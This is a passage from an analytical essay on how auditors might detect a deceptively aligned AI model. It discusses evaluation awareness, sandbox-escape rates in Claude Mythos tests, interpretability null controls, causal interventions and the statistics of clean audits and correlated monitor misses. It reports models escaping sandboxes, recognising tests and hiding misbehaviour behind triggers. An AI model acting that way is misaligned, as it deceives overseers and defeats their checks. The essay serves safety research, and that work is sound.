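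Evidence from planted cases is therefore only part of the argument, and Anthropic draws the weaker conclusion that unnoticed misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Using several grounds is sensible, but they are less independent than they look. Earlier models are reassuring only if they had no hidden aims, and Anthropic judged that partly with earlier versions of the same tests. If those tests all miss the same problem, a long series of clean results adds little. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

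An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, raises a similar concern. It argues that because most of the evaluators come from the same model family as Opus 4.8, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. It concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

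Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of its models' behaviour. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, kept the rating at "low". *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, as Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test and reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best score so far.

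Outside evaluators have not necessarily checked these conclusions. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, had ten business days of access to test Opus 5.5 before its release. It evaluated whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research, and says explicitly that its summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties.

The newest results show why internal readings could matter more as models improve. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials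 from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

But the new models also voiced suspicion of being in an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The lower escape rate could mean that Mythos 5.2 respects boundaries better, as model A would, or that it more often recognises a trap, as model B would. Recognition probably does not fully explain the lower rate, since Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and had almost the same escape rate, 3.3%. But a model can recognise an evaluation without voicing suspicion, so the comparison cannot rule out that explanation.

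Anthropic uses interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing to deal with this uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment remains low, but described marginal judgements about risk categories as "ultimately a function of vibes". Researchers could make the judgement about sandbox escapes less impressionistic by suppressing the model's representations of being in a test, confirming on separate prompts that it no longer recognises tests, and running the same scenarios again. A rate that stayed near 3% would favour the explanation that the model respects boundaries, while a rise towards 39% would suggest that much of the improvement depends on recognising the test.

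## Testing a method of interpretation when the right answer is unknown

If an auditor reports that model B's activations show it expects a test, there is no known right answer to check that reading against. Some checks don't need one. The easiest is to apply the same method to a network that cannot have any aims and see what results it gives.

### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions involved. The analysis tested so many locations that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

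*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In one demonstration, researchers gave the language model BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe on the activations could still distinguish favourable sentences from unfavourable ones better than chance. This can happen because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so the vectors computed from "dreadful" and "delightful" still differ and the probe can learn that difference.

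The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a *null model*, a network that lacks the mechanism in question. The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B null networks, then calculates:

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe scores 84% on the real network, and 3 of 100 random networks match or beat that. Then p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. The test is practical because it needs few random networks. With 20, the lowest possible p is 1/21, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

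The researchers tried this on a trained BERT. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of the network. Probes for parts of speech beat the random versions only in the middle layers. In another model, Pythia-160m, probes for the location of a named place eventually beat the null, although much of the geographical information was already in the vectors for the words themselves.

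An auditor's probe for whether a model expects a test might distinguish evaluation prompts from real ones 90% of the time. If probes on random networks reach 85%, most of that success comes from differences in wording, and only the remaining 5 points could reflect anything the model learned.

The choice of null determines what the comparison tests. Using a model with random weights tests whether training matters at all. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the later layers tests whether those layers add anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe would have found a pattern in arbitrary labels, and using a partly trained copy tests whether the result depends on later training.

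Sparse autoencoders also need such controls. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from random networks can get interpretability scores close to those from trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder, either its feature directions or its activation patterns. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a label such as "avoiding suspicion" is right, though these results don't show that every feature is meaningless.

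If a probe performs better on the trained network than on random networks, its finding depends on something the network learned. This is little evidence that the probe's label is right, because a trained network has learned many things, and a probe that really detects formal prose could pass as easily as one that detects the expectation of a test. Failing is more informative, because the auditor should then withdraw the claim that the model computes the concept, even though the information may well be present in its activations.

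### Several explanations for one network

An interpretation may pass a null control even though others fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this, for example, by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two input combinations that should return 1.

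The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour with everything else removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to assign each neuron in a circuit a logical role, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent assignments per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where each might be implemented. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

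The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found something similar outside toy networks, in GPT-2. In the main task, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The researchers searched for a small set of connections that could do this with all other connections cut, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same ones. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet the model chose the right name every time with either set. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set.

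However, some of the variety among the circuits arises because choosing between two names is an easy test. With one search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to get the task right, but by 34% when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues suspect that the overlap rises only because the stricter requirement retains connections irrelevant to the task. Alternatively, a more demanding test may rule out more explanations.

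*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) concludes from Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that structurally distinct circuits can implement identical functions, so an auditor who finds different circuits has not necessarily found different explanations. One task can also involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task often fails on another. An auditor therefore can't assume that a circuit for refusing harmful requests in one format explains refusals in every format.

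Non-uniqueness is a serious problem when the rival explanations differ about why the model behaves well, but harmless when they differ only about which neurons are involved. A minimal example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is easy to adapt to motives. Suppose a model has two internal signals, one meaning "this would be wrong" and the other "this is a test". Both are active on every harmful request in the test set and inactive on every harmless one, and the model refuses if either is active. The results then fit three explanations equally well. The model might refuse because complying would be wrong, because the request is a test, or for either reason. Choosing the simplest explanation would rule out the third, which is the true one.

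An auditor can remove the scruple signal and the suspicion signal in separate tests. If the model still refuses both times, neither signal is the whole explanation, but the auditor might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Activating each signal separately during a harmless request would show that either is enough to cause a refusal.

Until someone does such an experiment, the paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. In general terms, a researcher specifies the questions an explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. An explanation e then has an average error:

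L(e) = average over the questions of D(network's answer, answer predicted by e)

If several explanations share the lowest error, the data cannot distinguish between them. More data of the same kind will not help, but new kinds of question can. A search for a unique best explanation can therefore show that one explanation is the best of the candidates considered, for the questions asked, but it cannot rule out an explanation that nobody thought of.

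### Changing the supposed goal

*Causal abstraction* turns this kind of intervention into a systematic test. Researchers propose a simple program and ask whether the network responds to interventions as the program would. For model B, the test could go as follows:

1. Write a program with two variables, "the request is harmful" and "the prompt looks like a test". The program refuses if both are true and otherwise does as asked.
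2. Choose a part of the network's activations to stand for each variable.
3. Run the network on a harmful request in a test, and again on a harmful request from a real user. Copy the part that stands for "looks like a test" from the second run into the first.
4. Check whether the network now complies, as the program predicts.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps in which the network does what the program predicts. A high score is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe provides, because it shows that the chosen activations affect the model's behavior in the predicted way.

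The score does not show that "looks like a test" is the right name for the variable. If every test prompt is neatly formatted and every real one is messy, the auditor could rename the variable "is neatly formatted" and get the same score. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from translation. A model translating "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose a gender, and one neuron makes it choose the masculine. If every doctor in the data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first would mean that the model picks a gender because of the profession. Intervening on the neuron would not distinguish the two, but testing it on examples of males who are not doctors would. The auditor of model B likewise needs neat requests from real users and messy tests. The auditor also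 has to think of the right alternatives to test, which takes some luck.

An intervention can also disrupt a model without affecting the content it is supposed to target. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small Qwen model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions and new cities. But there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about particular cities. Replacing their activations with those from a question about a different city barely changed the lead, because the neurons were doing nearly the same thing on every question. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model needed.

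An auditor who zeroes a supposed "hostile intent" component and sees a model become harmless should therefore also replace the component with its value from unrelated prompts. The result of this control still needs some interpretation. In a second set of experiments, Yavuz copied 12 neurons' activations from a question such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into a riddle whose answer was the villain, Scar. The model often switched to Simba. But copying activations from an unrelated riddle also sharply reduced the correct answer's lead, so part of the effect was general disruption.

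A further difficulty is that researchers must choose how to translate activations into a program's variables, and a concept may be spread over many neurons in a complicated way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. In experiments with language models that had random weights and could not do the task of naming a recipient, they still reached perfect intervention accuracy on it, because the translation was powerful enough to supply the ability the models lacked.

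Researchers who use only simple, linear translations avoid this result, but they may miss an aim that the network encodes in some other way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow. A sensible auditor would start with the simplest translation, run the same procedure on random networks, and discount any accuracy that those networks also reach.

Hubinger pointed out a loophole in *causal scrubbing*, a related method that replaces the parts of a network that are irrelevant according to an explanation and checks that behaviour stays the same. An explanation in which the whole network is relevant passes automatically, because there is nothing to replace. Passing the test shows that the named parts are sufficient for the behaviour, but the auditor has to show separately that they are necessary.

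### Predictions made in advance

Researchers who already know how a model behaved can usually find an interpretation of its internals that explains the behavior. Requiring a prediction before anyone runs the model removes that advantage. Pando does this by scoring tools on how well they predict a model's answers to held-out inputs. For a new model, an auditor could write down what an interpretation implies the model will do in a hundred unfamiliar situations, then give the list to someone else to test.

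Hubinger considered this approach when he proposed judging developers by how well they understand their models, as well as by how the models behave. The approach is appealing because the events people fear, such as a model turning on its overseers once it can succeed, are examples of how the model generalises to new situations. But he doubted that success on testable cases would carry over to those events, because a model might wait for a sign that evaluators cannot fake. His example was a model that misbehaves only after seeing the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Such a model would pass every test that anyone could currently run.

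He also argued that good predictions may not require the relevant understanding. Someone who has read enough internet text can often guess what a language model will write next. A developer could also train a second, similar model and watch what it does, which might yield excellent predictions without anyone learning why either model behaves as it does.

The objection holds for average accuracy on ordinary prompts. If the sincere and strategic explanations of model B's helpfulness both predict that it will help 98% of the time, a thousand correct predictions don't favor either one. The auditor should choose cases where the two predictions differ. Suppose the auditor suppresses the model's representation of being in a test, and the sincere explanation still predicts help 95% of the time while the strategic one predicts it 20% of the time. One helpful reply then multiplies the odds of sincerity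 by 4.75, provided the suppression worked.

Asking for predictions about interventions also prevents a developer from using a trained twin as a shortcut. The twin would show what the original model writes on a given prompt, but not what the original would write after someone alters a particular direction in its activations. To learn that from the twin, the developer would have to find the corresponding direction in the twin, which is the interpretive work the test is meant to examine.

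None of this answers the worry about RSA-2048. A successful prediction shows that a reading captures something about the model beyond the cases used to produce it, but this evidence is strongest for cases like those tested. Applying it to a situation that nobody can stage requires an argument that the same mechanism will operate there. An auditor who understands the mechanism may be able to make that argument, but a record of correct predictions is not enough on its own.

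### When different methods agree

Two tools that read the same activations, as in the audit of Mythos Preview, may share errors. A probe, a gradient method and a behavioural experiment have less in common, so if all three indicate that a model refused because it suspected a test, a single flaw is unlikely to have produced the agreement. Agreement between two sparse autoencoders is much weaker evidence if the same language model wrote the labels for both.

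An auditor can partly measure the errors that two tools share without knowing any model's aims. In a random network, any report of a hidden aim is false. If each tool reports a hidden aim in about 10% of random networks and their errors are independent, both should report one in the same network about 1% of the time. If this happens about 8% of the time, most of their false reports are shared. Trained networks may mislead the tools in ways that random ones do not, so this gives only a minimum estimate of the overlap.

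An auditor can learn more when two methods disagree than when they agree. In Yavuz's experiment on capitals, zeroing the neurons suggested that they mattered a great deal, while substituting other values suggested that they hardly mattered. Both results were accurate, and together they showed that the neurons supplied a constant. An auditor who averaged them into a middling score would have missed this.

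Independent analysts provide another check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which different groups of neuroscientists reached different results from the same brain-imaging data and research question. An AI company could give several teams the same activations and ask each to infer the model's motive. If they all agreed, the company would know that the result did not depend on one team's choices. However, the teams could still share a mistaken theory of how motives appear in activations.

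### Standards proposed in 2026

Three papers from 2026 try to turn checks like these into general requirements. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted experiment could prove it wrong. They find that many current claims fall short because intervening on a feature changes several behaviours at once or affects similar inputs differently. Their definition of reproducibility includes holding up on new kinds of data. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat transcripts but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

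These requirements work well for a positive claim, such as "this model refuses because it suspects a test," because an opponent can see how to test it. A negative claim, such as "this model has no hidden aim," is much harder to test, since a search can fail either because there is nothing to find or because the auditors looked in the wrong places.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. They grade proposed actions by *concreteness* (how specific the action is) and *validation* (how much evidence there is that it helps). In a checklist, they ask researchers to beat simple alternatives such as prompting, test realistic models, and show that an intervention leaves other abilities intact.

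The comparison with prompting guards against crediting a tool with something that questioning the model would have revealed. But a tool can be useful even if its interpretation is wrong. If suppressing a feature labelled "wish to sabotage" makes a model write better code, a developer has reason to suppress it whatever it represents. The label's accuracy matters much more when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. A clean report leads to release, and evidence that this was a mistake may arrive only after deployment.

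Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, rank methods on five tiers, with each tier demanding stronger independent evidence:

1. The method suits its task, reflects how the system really works, and tells its users something relevant.
2. Independent experts can review its outputs efficiently, preferably without knowing which are genuine findings and which are *negative controls* that researchers have mixed in.
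3. Its results stay stable under small changes, and different users understand them in the same way.
4. It works across dozens of tasks, including some with a known right answer.
5. It leads to new experiments or interventions that succeed in the real world.

One method searches biological data for genes and other factors that act together. In a study of a heart condition, biologists reviewed the gene combinations it had found, mixed with middle-ranked and random ones, without being told which were which. An AI company could do the same by mixing real features with random directions and asking reviewers which ones explain the AI model's behavior. If reviewers found the random directions equally persuasive, their approval of the real features would be little evidence that those features explain the behavior.

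The analogy weakens after that. Biologists know about genes from other experiments, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what language models want. The fourth tier also relies on planted aims wherever it needs a right answer. The most useful parts of the framework for an auditor are its requirements for blind review and for tests designed in advance.

### Whether every check ends in behaviour

A sceptic could object that these methods still rely on the model's behaviour, so if model B can fake its behaviour, it can fake the audit. Researchers judge a circuit by whether it reproduces the model's outputs, an intervention by how it changes them, and a prediction by whether it matches them. Null controls can use labels that people give to texts, but those labels establish only what a text is about. For claims about aims, every check does seem to depend on behaviour.

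The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Model B chooses its answers based on the prompt. When an auditor overwrites B's representation of being in a test, the output is still behaviour, but B no longer has the information it used to decide when to behave well. Two models can therefore match on every test prompt and still differ sharply under that intervention. It is also not a flaw that the method ends in behaviour, since behaviour is the main evidence for an aim on both the behavioural and the inner-state account.

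A harder version of the regress remains. To interpret the experiment, the auditor must know that the intervention removed B's suspicion but left its ability to follow instructions intact. That requires another internal reading, which needs its own support, and no reading in the chain is guaranteed to be correct.

### How thermometers earned trust

Early thermometer makers had the same difficulty. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang asks how anyone could know that mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking would require comparing the mercury's height with the true temperature, which nobody could measure without a thermometer they already trusted.

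According to Chang, investigators started with an imperfect standard and improved it. People could feel that some things were hotter than others. Early instruments without numerical scales mostly agreed with touch, which gave investigators reason to trust the instruments and then to use them to correct touch. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water, while the instrument gives a single reading. Using these instruments, investigators found that freezing and boiling happened at roughly constant temperatures, and made these the fixed points of a scale. With better thermometers, they then found that the temperature of boiling was less constant than people had supposed, and refined the fixed points.

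Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed between the fixed points, and the fixed points could not settle which was right. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that did not require knowing the true temperature. If a type of thermometer is accurate, thermometers of that type should agree however they are built. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred them. His test showed that the mercury thermometers could not all be right, but it did not prove that the air thermometers were.

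Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. It shows why the regress need not be vicious, since a chain of checks can become more reliable even if its starting point is uncertain. Auditors can similarly train several probes for "expects a test" on different prompts and see whether the probes agree on new prompts. They can also start from cases where a model's behaviour makes its aim fairly obvious, build a tool that fits those cases, and later use the tool to correct some of the original judgements.

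The comparison fails in one important respect for model B, because a model can change in response to measurement. Putting a thermometer in water does not change how the water boils, so disagreement between thermometers had to come from the instruments or the conditions. A model that can detect an audit may act differently during it. Even if the model does not detect the audit, developers who train against a probe, or discard every version it flags, will tend to end up with models that the probe does not flag, whether or not those models' aims are good. Several similar probes could then agree perfectly and all be wrong.

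Another difference from thermometry is that anyone could make ice water to use as a fixed point, but there is no natural supply of models with known aims to use in the same way. Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity that obeys stable laws, while some models may have no definite aim to measure.

How badly the comparison fails depends on how the developer uses the tools. A model's weights are fixed while an auditor reads its activations, and the model usually can't detect the probe. If the developer has also kept the probe out of training and out of decisions about which versions to keep, the model has had little opportunity to adapt to it, and agreement between probes is roughly as strong evidence as it was for Regnault. Each time the developer uses a probe's results to change the model, that agreement becomes weaker evidence.

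## Finding a fault compared with clearing a model

When an internal reading suggests that a model has a fault, the auditor can look for the fault. The AuditBench investigator confirmed one model's bias against AI regulation this way, and if the reading had been misleading, the investigator would have wasted only a few questions. When a reading shows no fault, the auditor has no lead to follow and has to trust the reading itself. To clear a model on that basis, an audit would need something close to an intent oracle.

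Doctors make a similar distinction between ruling a disease in and ruling it out. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) describes a combined scheme for mammography in which clinics automatically call back patients with a confidently positive first test and excuse those with a confidently negative one from follow-up. Another examination will usually correct a mistaken call-back, but a patient excused by mistake gets no follow-up to catch the error.

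### Readings that start an investigation

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a bad hidden aim, and an internal tool flags 58 of them along with 180 of the 900 good models. Only 24% of its flags are correct, so a flag alone is a poor basis for an accusation. But auditors can then try to get each of the 238 flagged models to do something plainly bad. If they succeed with half of the flagged bad models and 1% of the flagged good ones, they will accuse 29 bad models and about 2 good ones, so 94% of their accusations will be correct. The tool lets them skip the other 762 models, but 42 of those are bad, and the follow-up will miss them.

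Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on legible evidence, recommends using internal methods in this way, to find bad behaviour that people can understand. He warns that auditors who search hard enough may be able to make any model look misaligned. If the search in the example drew bad behaviour from 20% of the flagged good models instead of 1%, only 45% of the accusations would be correct. Auditors can guard against this by searching equally hard on models they have good reason to trust.

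Amodei considers interpretability the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous. He writes that nobody has caught a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful or power-hungry thoughts, so people are left with vague theoretical arguments that some find compelling and others find laughable.

Greenblatt and Amodei could both be right about a reading that leads auditors to a harmful act. Greenblatt accepts that malign reasoning decoded from a model's internals could be convincing if it predicted the model's behaviour well. The two disagree about a reading that nobody can connect to behaviour. Greenblatt has the better case there, because someone who finds the theoretical arguments laughable can just as easily dispute the label on a feature. Even so, Greenblatt suggests that employees who believed such a reading could handle the model more cautiously, or that companies could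 commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to respond when a detector fires.

Confirming the behaviour does not confirm the suspected motive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself. That suspicion led his team to investigate, and they found that the model was just very confused.

### What a clean report leaves open

Let d be the share of bad models that a method detects and f the share of good models that it wrongly flags. After a clean report, the odds that a model is bad are:

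odds after = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) that a model has a bad hidden aim. The table shows the probability that remains after a clean report.

| Share of bad models detected | No false alarms | False alarms on half of good models |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% | 14.8% |
| 58% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

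The 58% is the success rate of the best set-up in AuditBench, and the 22% is the average across set-ups on its hardest models. These calculations are illustrations, not estimates for any real model, because the 10% is invented and the detection rates describe one agent looking for planted behaviours. The formula also treats every miss as a clean report, but the AuditBench agent could not report that a model was clean.

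Assuming no false alarms is optimistic. In an experiment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a model's answers and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. For an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk, Claude correctly found none in 8% of trials when the answers came from direct questioning, and in 49% and 53% under two other prompts. Under direct questioning, Claude typically invented a goal of maximising user engagement. An auditor could learn to discount such a vague goal, which would lower the false alarm rate.

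False alarms also make a clean report less reassuring, because fewer good models receive one. The method in the top row of the table flags half of the good models but only 22% of the bad ones, so a model it doesn't flag is more likely to be bad than one picked at random.

Even a perfect test record would leave some doubt. If a method caught all 56 AuditBench models, and those were 56 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate m would come from:

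(1 − m)⁵⁶ = 0.05

This gives m = 5.2%. With that miss rate, the same 10% starting probability and no false alarms, a clean report would leave a 0.6% chance of a bad aim. But the 56 models are not independent, because they were made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. If a method that catches one version of a behaviour always catches the other three, there are effectively only 14 trials, and the upper bound rises to 19%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent models with no misses.

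These bounds apply only to models drawn from the same population as the test models. A method that detects traces of narrow fine-tuning could catch all 3,000 test models and still miss every bad aim that arose in ordinary training.

A steady series of good audits has a similar weakness. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) models an audit that uncovers each hidden failure with probability p. If C cases are fine and U are hidden failures, true alignment is C/(C + U), while the audit reports about C/(C + pU). With 900 good cases, 100 hidden failures and p = 0.5, the audit finds about 50 failures and reports 94.7%, although the true figure is 90%. An auditor who knew p could correct this by dividing the 50 by 0.5. Without p, the auditor knows only that the true figure is no higher than the reported one. (An audit that instead estimates a success rate from a sample can err in the other direction,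 for example by choosing the hardest cases.)

If the hidden failures rise to 900 in a later generation and p falls to 5.6%, the audit again finds about 50 and reports 94.7%, but the true figure is 50%. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* treats such a fall in detection as plausible when selection has favoured a behaviour because it evades audits.

### Whether internal tools could clear a model

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. He also set a goal for Anthropic of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He was optimistic because recent progress had been fast. Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and had begun to trace how features combine into steps of reasoning.

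Amodei also thought that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million is at most 3% of the total. That may be enough to find a fault, if a relevant feature is among those 3%. To clear a model, an auditor would need a reason to think the other 97% contain nothing bad. Meeting the 2027 goal would not provide one either. If detecting "most" problems means detecting 90% of them, the developer in the example would still face a 1.1% chance of a bad aim.

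Amodei proposes treating interpretability as a test set, which is data kept out of training so that it can provide a fair check of the model. Developers would avoid training on internal readings and would limit how often the readings influence training decisions, because each use leaks some information about the test. This is a sound way to protect a tool's existing detection rate, but it doesn't measure that rate, and a tool kept out of training could still miss many faults.

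Anthropic has not yet based its safety case on such a scan. In its August 2026 risk report, readings of model internals were only one part of the evidence.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he once hoped to clear models by understanding them almost completely, so that the parts nobody understood would be too small to contain deception. He gave up that hope because models turned out to be too messy, and he doubts that anything else can provide a guarantee. He compares this to trying to guarantee that a particular person will never betray you. *Neel Nanda*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024. When he explained his team's shift to a more pragmatic approach in December 2025, he cited research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

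In the discussion of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one reader asked whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. Another suggested running only the part they understood, which would remove the need to prove that the rest was harmless. A third objected that existing explanations address only small parts of a model and account for perhaps 20–50% of those parts. A system built from those explanations would probably be too weak to replace the original. It could also carry over hidden information in the exact values of its activations, even if every feature had a sensible label.

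Nanda's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He clarified in the discussion that he meant interpretability alone would not be highly reliable for establishing a lack of deception. He also said he would be shocked if probes could exceed 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models. Amodei's diagnostic scan could therefore find many problems without contradicting Nanda. Nanda has the stronger position on clearing models at present, because the measured detection rates are far below what clearing would require and come from tests on planted behaviours.

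### Several methods with the same blind spots

Nanda wants interpretability to be one layer in a portfolio of safeguards. How much a portfolio helps depends on whether its methods fail on the same models. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared. The same arithmetic applies to audits, although the techniques they studied were training and design methods.

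Medical statisticians have a formula for two tests. Hudak, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests*, use it to study how well shortened thigh bones and shortened upper-arm bones on an ultrasound indicate Down syndrome. If the tests detect shares d₁ and d₂ of true cases, then:

probability that both miss = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) + c

Here c is the covariance between the two results among true cases. It is zero if the tests are independent and positive if they tend to miss the same cases. Its maximum is min(d₁, d₂) − d₁d₂.

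For two audit methods that each detect 58% of bad models, c, the covariance between their misses, can be as high as 0.244. The pair misses 17.6% of bad models if the methods are independent and 42% if they always miss the same ones. Suppose a model has a 10% starting probability of a bad aim and the methods give no false alarms. After two clean reports, that probability falls to 1.9% if the methods are independent. If they always miss the same models, it falls only to 4.5%, the same as after one clean report. If c is halfway between its values in these two cases, the probability is 3.2%. If the methods never missed the same model, c would be negative and the pair would catch every bad model.

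Methods can miss the same models without sharing a technical flaw. Hudak and colleagues note that diagnostic tests agree more than expected when a disease varies in severity, because severe cases are easier for every test to detect. Detection methods could likewise agree because some bad aims are easier to detect than others. Suppose each method catches 90% of the easy half of bad models and 26% of the hard half, or 58% overall. If the methods' errors are independent within each half, two methods together miss 28% of bad models, compared with 17.6% if their errors were independent across all bad models. Ten methods miss 2.5%, about 140 times as many as they would under full independence. If none of the methods can detect a model like B, adding more of them will not help.

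AuditBench gives some reason to expect this pattern, since many tools did poorly on the same hard group of models. More encouragingly, Petri's summaries and plain chat each did better on a different behaviour. A developer can look for methods that miss different models by recording which models each method misses, not just how many. This is straightforward for planted behaviours, but for unplanted aims the covariance between the methods' misses is as unknown as their detection rates.

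Auditors from different companies may not make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. On one set of benchmark questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. This evidence comes from benchmark questions rather than audits, but language models now label features, conduct investigations and judge the results, so a more capable auditor could be more accurate on average but also more likely to share another auditor's mistakes.

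How auditors combine methods should also depend on what they want to learn. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested a monitor built on sparse autoencoder features together with a simple hand-written rule. It concluded that raising an alarm when *either* monitor fires helps if they miss different cases, while requiring *both* to fire helps if they have different false alarms. If two independent methods each detect 58% of bad models and wrongly flag 20% of good ones, requiring both to flag a model cuts false alarms to 4% but also cuts detection to 34%. That may suit an auditor who wants strong leads. Accepting a flag from either method raises detection to 82%, which is better for clearing models, but wrongly flags 36% of good ones.

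False alarms become more likely as auditors add methods. With ten such methods, 89% of good models would set off at least one alarm. The developer would then have to investigate nearly every model and decide which alarms to dismiss, and a dismissed alarm might be the only sign of a real fault.

### Checking for something that rules deception out

Hubinger has proposed that auditors check for a precursor condition that rules out *deceptive alignment*, instead of searching for deception itself. A deceptively aligned model, much like model B, behaves well in training so that it can pursue another aim later. Hubinger's usual example of such a condition is *myopia*, which roughly means that a model's goals concern only its current answer, not later consequences. A myopic model would have no reason to cooperate now for the sake of an opportunity after release.

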